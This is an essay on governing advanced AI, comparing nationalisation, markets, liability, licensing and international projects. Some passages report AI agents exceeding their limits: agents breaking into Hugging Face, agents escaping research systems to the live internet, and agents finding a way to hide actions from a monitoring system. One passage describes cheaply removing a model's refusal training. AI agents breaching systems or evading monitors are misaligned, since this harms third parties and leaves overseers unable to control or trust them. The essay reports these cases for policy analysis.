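AI could replace most of the people who read and listen for a government's surveillance agencies. Suppose a government had 10,000 words of messages, transcripts and other records a day for each of 342 million people, or about 4.4 trillion tokens a day in total. Companies already charge ten cents per million tokens for some small models. At that price, an AI could read everything for about $445,000 a day, or $162 million a year. Paying 1.9 million officers $100,000 each would cost $190 billion a year.

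This calculation leaves out the cost of collecting the records. A cheap model would also make many mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, 342,000 innocent people would come under suspicion. That would discourage a careful government from using the system, but might not deter one trying to frighten its critics.

It is fairly well established that AI makes mass surveillance easier. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) concludes that AI greatly reduces the money and labour surveillance needs, and reports that digital methods of authoritarian control are spreading in democracies as well as dictatorships. Amodei argues that the law has not kept up, so a surveillance programme could become much more intrusive without clearly breaking it.

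The American record of checking state power is mixed. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected the phone records of millions of Americans under orders from a secret court. The intelligence committees in Congress knew about the programme, but the public learned of it only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents. Two years later, an appeals court found it unlawful and Congress ended the bulk collection. Constitutional checks worked, but late, and they depended on a person who was willing to break the rules by going to the press, which an AI system doing the same job would probably not do.

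Surveillance can also pay for better AI. Grey and Segerie cite research on facial recognition in which companies that won government surveillance contracts went on to produce 48.6 per cent more software. Governments get better tools, companies get money and data, and both have a reason to continue. These companies are private, so a state can build a powerful surveillance system without owning the developers.

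The government doesn't need a national project to use AI for mass surveillance. It could buy a model from a willing supplier or download an open-weight one, and the model wouldn't have to be at the frontier. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance therefore gave Americans limited protection. A national project would still make the problem worse, because it would bring the best AI and many of the people who understand it inside the government, and leave fewer outside companies that could refuse or raise the alarm.

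According to the summary in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei's general rule is that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents. This is a good principle but too vague for a court to apply. Congress would need to say which records officials may combine, for what purpose and with whose permission.

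### Comparing the dangers

Fear of a coup is a reason to spread AI among more developers, but spreading it too widely could help criminals, terrorists and hostile states. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) warns that advanced AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to create while separating that ability from the social and legal systems that hold people responsible.

| Danger | Who could stop it? | How soon would people notice? | Could anyone undo it? |
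|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by an executive | Courts, Congress, officers and rival AI developers, unless AI had replaced or outmatched them | Within hours if troops moved; perhaps years if the leader took control gradually | Probably, if it failed early; perhaps never, if AI enforced the new regime |
| Domination by one company | The government, while it remained stronger than the company; rivals and customers to some extent | Its growth would be visible for years, but its use of unreleased AI might not be | Yes, through regulation, a break-up or seizure, if the state acted in time |
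| Dangerous capability in many hands | Developers before release; afterwards, police and defenders could stop only some attacks | Often only after an attack, and perhaps later still for a biological one | People could repair some damage, but nobody could recall every copy of the AI |

Domination by a company looks like the easiest danger to reverse, if the state stays independent and acts early. The US Justice Department sued AT&T, the telephone monopoly, in 1974, and the company broke up in 1984. Ten years could be much too long if AI were improving quickly, though a government facing an emergency would have faster options than an antitrust case. Corporate and state domination could also merge. Aguirre expects a few giant companies to run much of society through AI, and thinks they might take over governments or governments might take over them.

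There is much better evidence that dangerous capabilities can spread than that AI could enable a coup, so misuse by many people currently looks like the more immediate danger. Criminals and foreign governments have already used stolen hacking tools, and many people would be able to misuse a powerful open-weight model without anyone's help. A coup would require far more advanced AI, or at least a leader who could overcome whatever human resistance remained.

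With advanced AI, a regime that took power in a coup might last much longer. Grey and Segerie note that the abolition of slavery and votes for women both required people to challenge those in power. If earlier rulers had been able to watch everyone and enforce every order automatically, those movements might have failed. Dictatorships have usually ended when the ruler died, allies turned against him, or people rebelled. AI could help a regime find rebels and replace disloyal allies, and it could serve a chosen successor after the ruler died.

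Putting every powerful model into one secure government project would reduce the danger from criminals but increase the danger from the project's own leaders. The case for doing it would be stronger if the models could help almost anyone build a biological weapon, and if Congress and the courts could still inspect the project and overrule its leaders. The case would be much weaker if the models mainly helped governments watch and control people, or if the president had already removed the officials whose job was to object.

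## Can markets and dispersed development keep advanced AI in check?

Some people distrust presidents and chief executives equally and would rather put nobody in charge. They want many companies to compete and anyone to be able to build on published models, and they expect customers, courts and rivals to punish recklessness. The classic argument for this approach comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who asked in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) how a society can use knowledge that no single person has. A shipper knows which vessel will sail half empty next week, and an estate agent knows which house is about to come up for sale. Such facts change daily, so a planning board could never collect them in time.

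Hayek thought prices solve this problem. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know why it became scarce.

This reasoning works well for the uses of AI, because hospitals, law firms and farms each know what they would pay a model to do, and no ministry could list all those uses in advance. It works badly for the dangers, because nobody has to pay for the risk a model poses to strangers. The model's price therefore doesn't rise with that risk, as the price of tin does when buyers compete for a scarce supply. Hayek recognised this limit in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he wrote that prices cannot deal with factory smoke or the damage from cutting down forests, and that society needs some other way to regulate them.

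Adam Thierer cites the same book in his June 2026 essay against nationalising AI for the R Street Institute. If the state owned part of the industry, he argues, officials would have to decide which firms deserve support, which technical methods to develop and which uses are acceptable. Companies would then focus on pleasing officials, and slow reviews would protect the firms that already had approval. One of his examples is the US government's special stake in US Steel, which it used to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He also fears for free speech. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their news coverage, and an official with a stake in an AI company could put similar pressure on the company over its models' output.

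Thierer's examples are good evidence that politicians use whatever control they have for political ends, but they provide little evidence of how a market would deal with a dangerous model. He prefers "generally applicable regulations" to state ownership but does not say which regulations would prevent a catastrophe, and he counts licensing among the things that stifle innovation.

Amodei agrees with him that government is slow. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But Amodei thinks this mismatch in speed is a reason for legislators to hurry.

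### Dispersed power and published weights

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, agrees with Thierer about the danger of central control but is much more worried than Thierer about the technology. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he argued that society should speed up inventions that favour defenders over attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. He called this approach "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised, or democratic) acceleration.

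Markets will probably underfund these defences, because anyone who pays to filter the air in a railway station mostly protects people who contribute nothing. Buterin's plan therefore needs public or charitable money. Although he is one of the best-known advocates of dispersed power, he doesn't rely on it alone. In a January 2025 follow-up essay, he supported making users and developers legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he wanted the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, which no market could provide. This would rely on chips that stop working without regular approval from several international bodies.

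Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, make a similar case. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes them as saying that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", because more people could then help society withstand and recover from AI's disruptions. They compare this with making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. But governments built most of the roads and made seat belts compulsory, so the comparison supports regulation at least as well as it supports wide access.

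Open-weight models are the most direct way to disperse AI. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that they keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model or sell access to it, so the owner of a closed model cannot charge much more for similar quality. Outside researchers can inspect the weights. No government or company can switch the model off for everyone, the way Claude Fable 5 was switched off.

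How much open-weight models restrain the leading companies depends on how good the models are. The blogger Zvi wrote in November 2026 that open models were very far behind closed ones, and that none had reached Fable's level. Open models could still hold down the price of routine work, such as translation, but they did little to limit the power of a company with the best AI.

Supporters of open models face an awkward trade-off. An open model can challenge the frontier companies only if it is nearly as capable as their models, and a model that capable would also have the hacking skill that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos. Its developer could train it to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo such training. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

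In July 2025 Altman delayed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years to allow more safety tests. His reason was that nobody can recall weights after their release, according to *Techcrunch*, a Greek article on Liberal.gr that relays an American report. OpenAI released the model that August. Anthropic is more cautious. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its statement that it has "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", though it worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks. It also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

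A gap of several months between closed and open models could give defenders time to repair their software before criminals got similar hacking tools for free. It would help much less against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

Another form of dispersal would let many people vote on what to build. In *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) propose groups that record their votes, funding and model changes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. The ledger could also hold a permanent public record of AI accidents, like the records that have made flying safer. The three worked for Algovera, a company that funds AI projects this way and paid for the paper.

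They acknowledge the risks of voter-run groups. Coordinated buyers could buy enough votes to take control. If a project discovered a method that might lead to AGI, it would have to tell its voters about the method to ask whether to proceed, and any voter could leak it. An AI could earn money and buy compute through such a group with no human involved, and would then be hard to shut down. These groups also have far less money than frontier training needs, so the accident ledger is probably the more practical proposal.

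### Would customers leave an unsafe supplier?

Customers can discipline a company only if they can tell that its product is unsafe, care about the danger and have a safer alternative. Airlines roughly meet these conditions, because a crash is public and kills passengers. AI meets them for some everyday faults, since a business soon notices if a model leaks its files or invents legal cases.

The summer of 2026 was a partial test with more serious faults. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, yet Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI over the next three months. He mainly attributes this to quality, because users disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45 per cent that quarter, to $16.8 billion. Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by its own models, so a customer who wanted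 to switch for safety reasons had no obvious alternative.

Customers sometimes react to a company's principles, as when Claude's popularity jumped after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. But that dispute was public and easy to follow, unlike a company's handling of its test systems.

Even well-informed customers would have little reason to protect outsiders, and buying from a careful supplier doesn't protect an organisation from the risks created by somebody else's supplier. Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's test. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

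Better disclosure might help outsiders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about risks to everyone else. He notes that investors got the prospectus as a result of the railway manias, and he wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. This would tell people about the risks they face, but they would still need a way to make the company act on them.

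### Liability and the limits of bankruptcy

Liability law gives outsiders that power by letting them sue. If a company must pay for the harm it causes, it should take any precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution is likely to prevent. This works only if victims can show who harmed them, a court holds the company responsible, and the company has enough money to pay.

California is testing the idea. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his claim that the attack on Hugging Face was "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during tests, not confirmed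 cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found.

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted every incident as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000 for each of the two named OpenAI entities, which is trivial for a company worth $1.25 trillion. But a court could count the violations differently. Bonta also wants the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and order OpenAI to change its practices. No court had ruled on the claims by late November.

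Other lawsuits concern harm to people rather than computers. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight other states have sued over dangerous advice and harm to children from ChatGPT. British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the gunman's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). These cases could make companies more careful about common, traceable harms. Governments brought them all, which also shows that liability depends on the state.

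Most accident law requires victims to prove that a company was careless, which is difficult when nobody agrees on what careful AI development looks like. Aguirre would remove that burden for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Their developers would be strictly liable and would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. This would give companies a financial reason to build narrower tools.

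No form of liability can make a company pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Suppose a new model has a 1 per cent chance of helping someone cause a pandemic that bad. The expected harm is $160 billion, so society should be willing to spend $50 billion to remove the risk. But a company worth $1.5 trillion has an expected loss of at most $15 billion, so taking the risk would be cheaper for it than spending the $50 billion. Nor could anyone enforce liability after a disaster that killed everyone.

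### What insurers will cover

Insurance can make companies pay regularly for the risk of a rare disaster. An insurer that expects a company to cause large losses will charge it more, inspect its work or refuse to cover it. American fire insurers did this effectively from the 1890s by supporting a laboratory that tested electrical equipment. Fires were common and most destroyed only a few buildings, so insurers had plenty of data and enough money to pay claims.

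An AI catastrophe has neither of these advantages. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that no single insurer may be able to cover one, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may not either, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies have good reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, because investors may sue over any they omit, but there is also evidence from insurers themselves. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

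Private insurers faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s and would offer only $60 million of cover for each reactor. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of government cover and limited the industry's liability to the combined $560 million. Without that help, private companies might not have built reactors. Nothing in a market stops AI companies from operating without enough cover, although a free-market advocate could reasonably say that builders should wait if nobody will insure their technology.

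### Auditors on the company's terms

An auditor must see enough to find faults, be free to publish them, and report to someone who can act. OpenAI tried an early version of such an audit from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent it one researcher. The researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

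In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is more limited. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine different parts of its work. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside the company for four months. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

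The terms give Apollo some independence. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings, and that Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI also chose the assessors and can decide whether to invite them back. Credit-rating agencies similarly depended on the banks whose mortgage securities they rated before the 2008 financial crisis, and they gave top ratings to many securities that failed.

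### Rivals who test each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. In one test, Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions when unsure of the facts, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

But competitors can test only the models they can access, and the worst accidents of 2026 involved tests and unreleased models inside the companies. Competitors also have less reason to criticise a fault they share. Outsiders noticed the Hugging Face break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, which supports Hayek's point that useful knowledge is scattered. But Hugging Face was the victim, and it learned of the attack only after it had begun.

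### Is there a competitive market?

The leading models are close in quality, so a buyer who dislikes one company's prices or politics can find a comparable product. According to Zvi, in November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Neon was one point behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an index of benchmark scores from the research firm Artificial Analysis. Thierer notes that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago.

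Becoming a seller is much harder. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion. It has promised to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, and up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) and the figures Zvi quotes. All four suppliers also develop their own models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns investors its cloud providers might favour their own products in pricing or in access to compute.

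A few large companies compete in frontier AI, and they also sell to and invest in one another. This is still much better than a monopoly for prices and choice. But Hayek's argument is about knowledge spread among very many people, while a handful of executives make the decisions about frontier training. Newcomers can build on open-weight models at far less cost, which is one of the best economic arguments for them.

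The cost of compute also affects safety because it makes slowing down expensive. Anthropic owes most of its bills however little it sells. It will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month when all the capacity is available, so leaving that capacity idle for six weeks would waste more than $4 billion.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies slowed down anyway. OpenAI's pauses mostly involved reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes.

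| What OpenAI stopped | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | Better isolation of its research systems and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | OpenAI restarted it after smaller runs to test its safeguards |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Security repairs and a block on internet access |

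The September pause produced useful results. OpenAI set teams of agents to try to escape from its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. It also reported a weakness in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so people outside the company benefited too.

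The pauses cost OpenAI money. Its new monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports experts' view that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI continued to work on products for customers.

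The pauses probably didn't slow AI development much overall. When OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra-class models in August, it gave them about 59 per cent fewer chips the following week. But it gave other models about 17 per cent more, which made up most of the difference, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

Anthropic also decided for itself when to end its pauses. It had paused external hacking tests and riskier training for several weeks, and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks.

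All these pauses were too short to show whether a company would stop for a year, or stop while a rival was about to overtake it.

### Promises with conditions

Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The promise therefore no longer applies in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. In its prospectus, Anthropic says it may delay or withhold a model for safety reasons but warns that this could harm its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

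OpenAI took the opposite approach, at least in its statements. *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, an online forum discussion, quotes Altman's statement in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI also says it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but it decides for itself when that is the case.

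Many people inside the companies think individual restraint is not enough. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which later passed 1,300 signatures. The signatories include Amodei, two of his co-founders and Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* and Willison. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. As Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

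Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording. Free-market critics can reasonably suspect large companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller ones. But the signatories include Ilya Sutskever, whose company, Safe Superintelligence, is much smaller than OpenAI, and many ordinary employees with little to gain from such rules.

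Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed independent evaluators inside each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Companies could not easily coordinate their pace by themselves even if every chief executive agreed, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. They would probably need the government's permission to slow down together, and its help to catch anyone who cheated.

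## What arrangements lie between a state monopoly and a free market?

A government could help AI companies slow down together without owning them all. It could license private companies, form a partnership with its allies, or hand the most dangerous work to an international body. The table compares five such designs with a national project that has strong internal safeguards.

| Design | Owner | Who votes | Who approves a large training run | Who approves release |
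|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed companies with outside evaluators inside them | Shareholders | Shareholders, who elect each board | The regulator | The regulator |
| US-led allied partnership | Governments and companies | Probably nobody; Washington consults the others | The US government | The US government |
| International project modelled on Intelsat | Member states and investors | States, by investment; the US has 52% | A simple majority, so the US alone | Two-thirds of votes and of founding states |
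| Exclusive multinational laboratory | Member states | Member states, on terms a treaty would set | The laboratory, which must stop if it cannot prove safety | The laboratory, after safety checks |
| Company open to investors worldwide | Shareholders in many countries | Shareholders, some with many votes per share | The company, unless its host government forbids it | The same |
| National project with safeguards | The US government | Members of an expert board | The board | Project leaders, with the board's consent on key decisions |

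### Licences, with evaluators inside the company

Licensing leaves the companies in private hands but lets officials block a model before training and again before release. Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, describes how such a system might develop in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Before a frontier training run, a company would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power stations already do this. Independent assessors would check the safety case, and in time the company might need the regulator's approval to start, as it would for a rocket launch. The regulator would decide again before release, and could demand more tests or further training.

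A company that refused to take part would lose access to the huge numbers of advanced chips that frontier training needs. Inspectors would also look for secret training runs. They could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip busy with hidden training would not answer in time. If a company secretly used 1 per cent of its chips and inspectors challenged 500, the chance of missing every busy chip would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The method would fail if the company had chips the inspectors did not know about, so it also needs a reliable register of chips.

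A safety case can mislead the regulator if the company leaves out its worst results. Evaluators working inside the company could check the case against what they had seen. OpenAI invited evaluators in during 2026, but in a licensing system the regulator could choose and pay the evaluators and receive their reports. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the US government already places its own staff in defence contractors' plants to monitor production and quality. He shares Aschenbrenner's worry that written rules would be too slow in a rapid takeoff, and suggests placing officials inside the company or having a board monitor it continuously.

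Stationing a regulator's evaluators inside AI companies would partly solve the problem of slow oversight, because an evaluator on site could act the same day. But evaluators would need the legal power to stop work and enough skill to know when to use it. Years inside one company might also make them reluctant to embarrass the people they work with, so the regulator would probably have to rotate them.

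### A partnership led by the United States

Belfield also considers a joint project between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. He ranks it against a private project and a purely national one on seven desirable properties, where 1 is best:

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people widely accept it as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
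| Secure: thieves cannot take its models | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: it tests models rigorously before using them | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: it does not drive a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: it does not provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by those who run it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The partnership ranks first on five properties and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, which he offers as a contribution to a debate he does not expect to settle.

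His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs and received access according to what they paid. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. The partnership would start with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance and training one frontier model. If that went well, it would build a larger computing cluster every year or two. Chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership, so the remaining companies would join even without a law forcing them to merge. The partnership would pass older chips on to licensed firms in the member countries, where users could reach the models through the partnership or through those firms.

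Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions, because it would not risk being outvoted. This weakens the case for the high ratings on safety and resistance to misuse, which depend partly on having several decision-makers. Allies could object or leave. They would have real influence while the United States still needed Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, but less once the chips were in American data centres.

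Two international arrangements would support the partnership. An International AI Agency would check that each country regulated frontier AI properly, much as nuclear inspectors check reactors. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries that failed the check could not import the best chips. Engineers might later design chips that would not begin a large training run until every party had approved it with a cryptographic key. This would give each ally a veto, and so far more power than the partnership's own rules would. But the hardware would take years to develop, and the US government would have to agree to buy it.

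Belfield would exclude China from the partnership because he thinks the risk of espionage would be unacceptable. He hopes the partnership could reassure Beijing by sharing edited versions of its risk assessments. China might instead see an alliance that is denying it chips while building the most powerful AI in the world.

### How Intelsat shared ownership and votes

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Will MacAskill, a philosopher, and Rose Hadshar recount its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Members supplied capital and received satellite service, technical information and a return on their investment. COMSAT, an American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system, while other firms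 competed to build the satellites.

A country's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which the founders estimated from its telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. New members could hold no more than 17 per cent between them, and the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

The United States could not make every decision alone, though. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 per cent, so Washington also needed some European support. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the extra share required fell to 8.5 per cent. So if the other three sided with Washington, European countries could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

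The allies accepted American control because it was temporary. The founders had promised to renegotiate, and from 1973 the American vote could not exceed 40 per cent. COMSAT lost management of the system by 1979. Intelsat had covered every inhabited continent by 1969, and a Soviet rival founded in 1971 stayed small. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after fibre-optic cables and other satellite systems had taken much of its business.

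Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will share control of a valuable technology when it gains from doing so. It wanted to win friends in poorer countries during the Cold War, and it could not do that by imposing a system on them. But it had much less to lose than it would by sharing control of AGI, because armed forces used separate satellites for their secrets and a country that controlled Intelsat could not have used it to defeat the others.

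### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill bases a detailed plan on this history in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later.

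Under the plan, the United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders would together own 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that obey the plan's limits on training, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent. One or more existing AI companies would do the research under contract. Their training runs might be three or ten times larger than otherwise, which would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts this because a project far ahead of its competitors could pause without being overtaken.

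Members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved them. Countries outside the project that kept to the same limit would get a share of its profits, restricted access to its models and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all trade in AI.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the contractor, deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The second condition is more important because the United States might be able to meet the first by itself. Companies could buy shares but would have no votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, and members counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or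 67.5 per cent.

The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the same note, requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, without also requiring the founders' agreement. Any of the other eight governments would be wise to insist on restoring that requirement.

The plan also includes physical checks on American power. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. If the technology allows, the project would split the model's encrypted weights between the founding countries, and six of them would have to agree before anyone could use the model. MacAskill concedes that the US government might refuse these terms. In a milder version, each founding country would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

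He has become less sure that the world needs an international project. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve gradually and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make it do what people want.

### One laboratory for the whole world

MacAskill's plan would still let other developers train large models if the project approved. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose letting only one institution in the world develop advanced AI. It would employ scientists from many countries and might be based in a neutral place such as Singapore. The scientists would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable ones, and if they failed, they would stop until someone made a breakthrough.

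Member governments would make cloud companies block large training runs everywhere else, and would stop exporting AI chips to countries that did not join. Smaller, specialised AI could still be developed. The proposal suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run, but OpenAI had already used about 20 times as many to train GPT-4. The ban would therefore have halted frontier development at once, as intended. The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to that.

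The laboratory would share medical and scientific discoveries with every member, and later the profits from more general AI. Its staff would face prison for leaking secrets and could not do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that open membership conflicts with this secrecy. They suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the most sensitive research. The others would have to trust those few with the most powerful technology in the world.

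People often compare such a laboratory to CERN. CERN can welcome scientists from rival countries because its particle physics has little military use, whereas every member's intelligence service would want the AI models. Bostrom adds that some staff might have diplomatic protection, which would make espionage even harder to prevent. He also doubts that an international body could work as fast as a company. Speed would matter less if the ban held, since the laboratory would have no competitors.

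### Shares for foreigners

In the arrangement Bostrom calls Open Global Investment, one or more private companies would develop AGI under their own government's rules, and people and governments all over the world could buy shares in them. Public wealth funds could invest too, and a single foreign country might own up to 20 per cent. Bostrom would rather rely on property law, which investors already understand, than on a new international institution.

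He hopes this would make rival countries less desperate to build AGI first, because they would share in the profits if an American company succeeded. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 was a step in this direction.

Bostrom argues that his plan is fairer than nationalisation, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's share ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans.

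These figures indicate who would get the money better than who would have the power. Bostrom illustrates how a company might separate the two by imagining ordinary shares with one vote each and founders' shares with 1,000. If 1 per cent of a million shares were founders' shares, they would carry 10 million votes against 990,000 for all the others, or about 91 per cent of the total. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that he would like votes to be widely spread, but a company that wanted to keep its founders in charge could easily choose a similar structure.

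The host government could still forbid a dangerous training run or release. But it would promise not to seize the company, and the company could make seizure harder by keeping some of its data centres abroad. Foreign governments might also hold keys that the American data centres needed to keep running. With nine key-holders, for example, the data centres could shut down whenever fewer than four sent their regular signal, so it would take at least six countries to stop the company.

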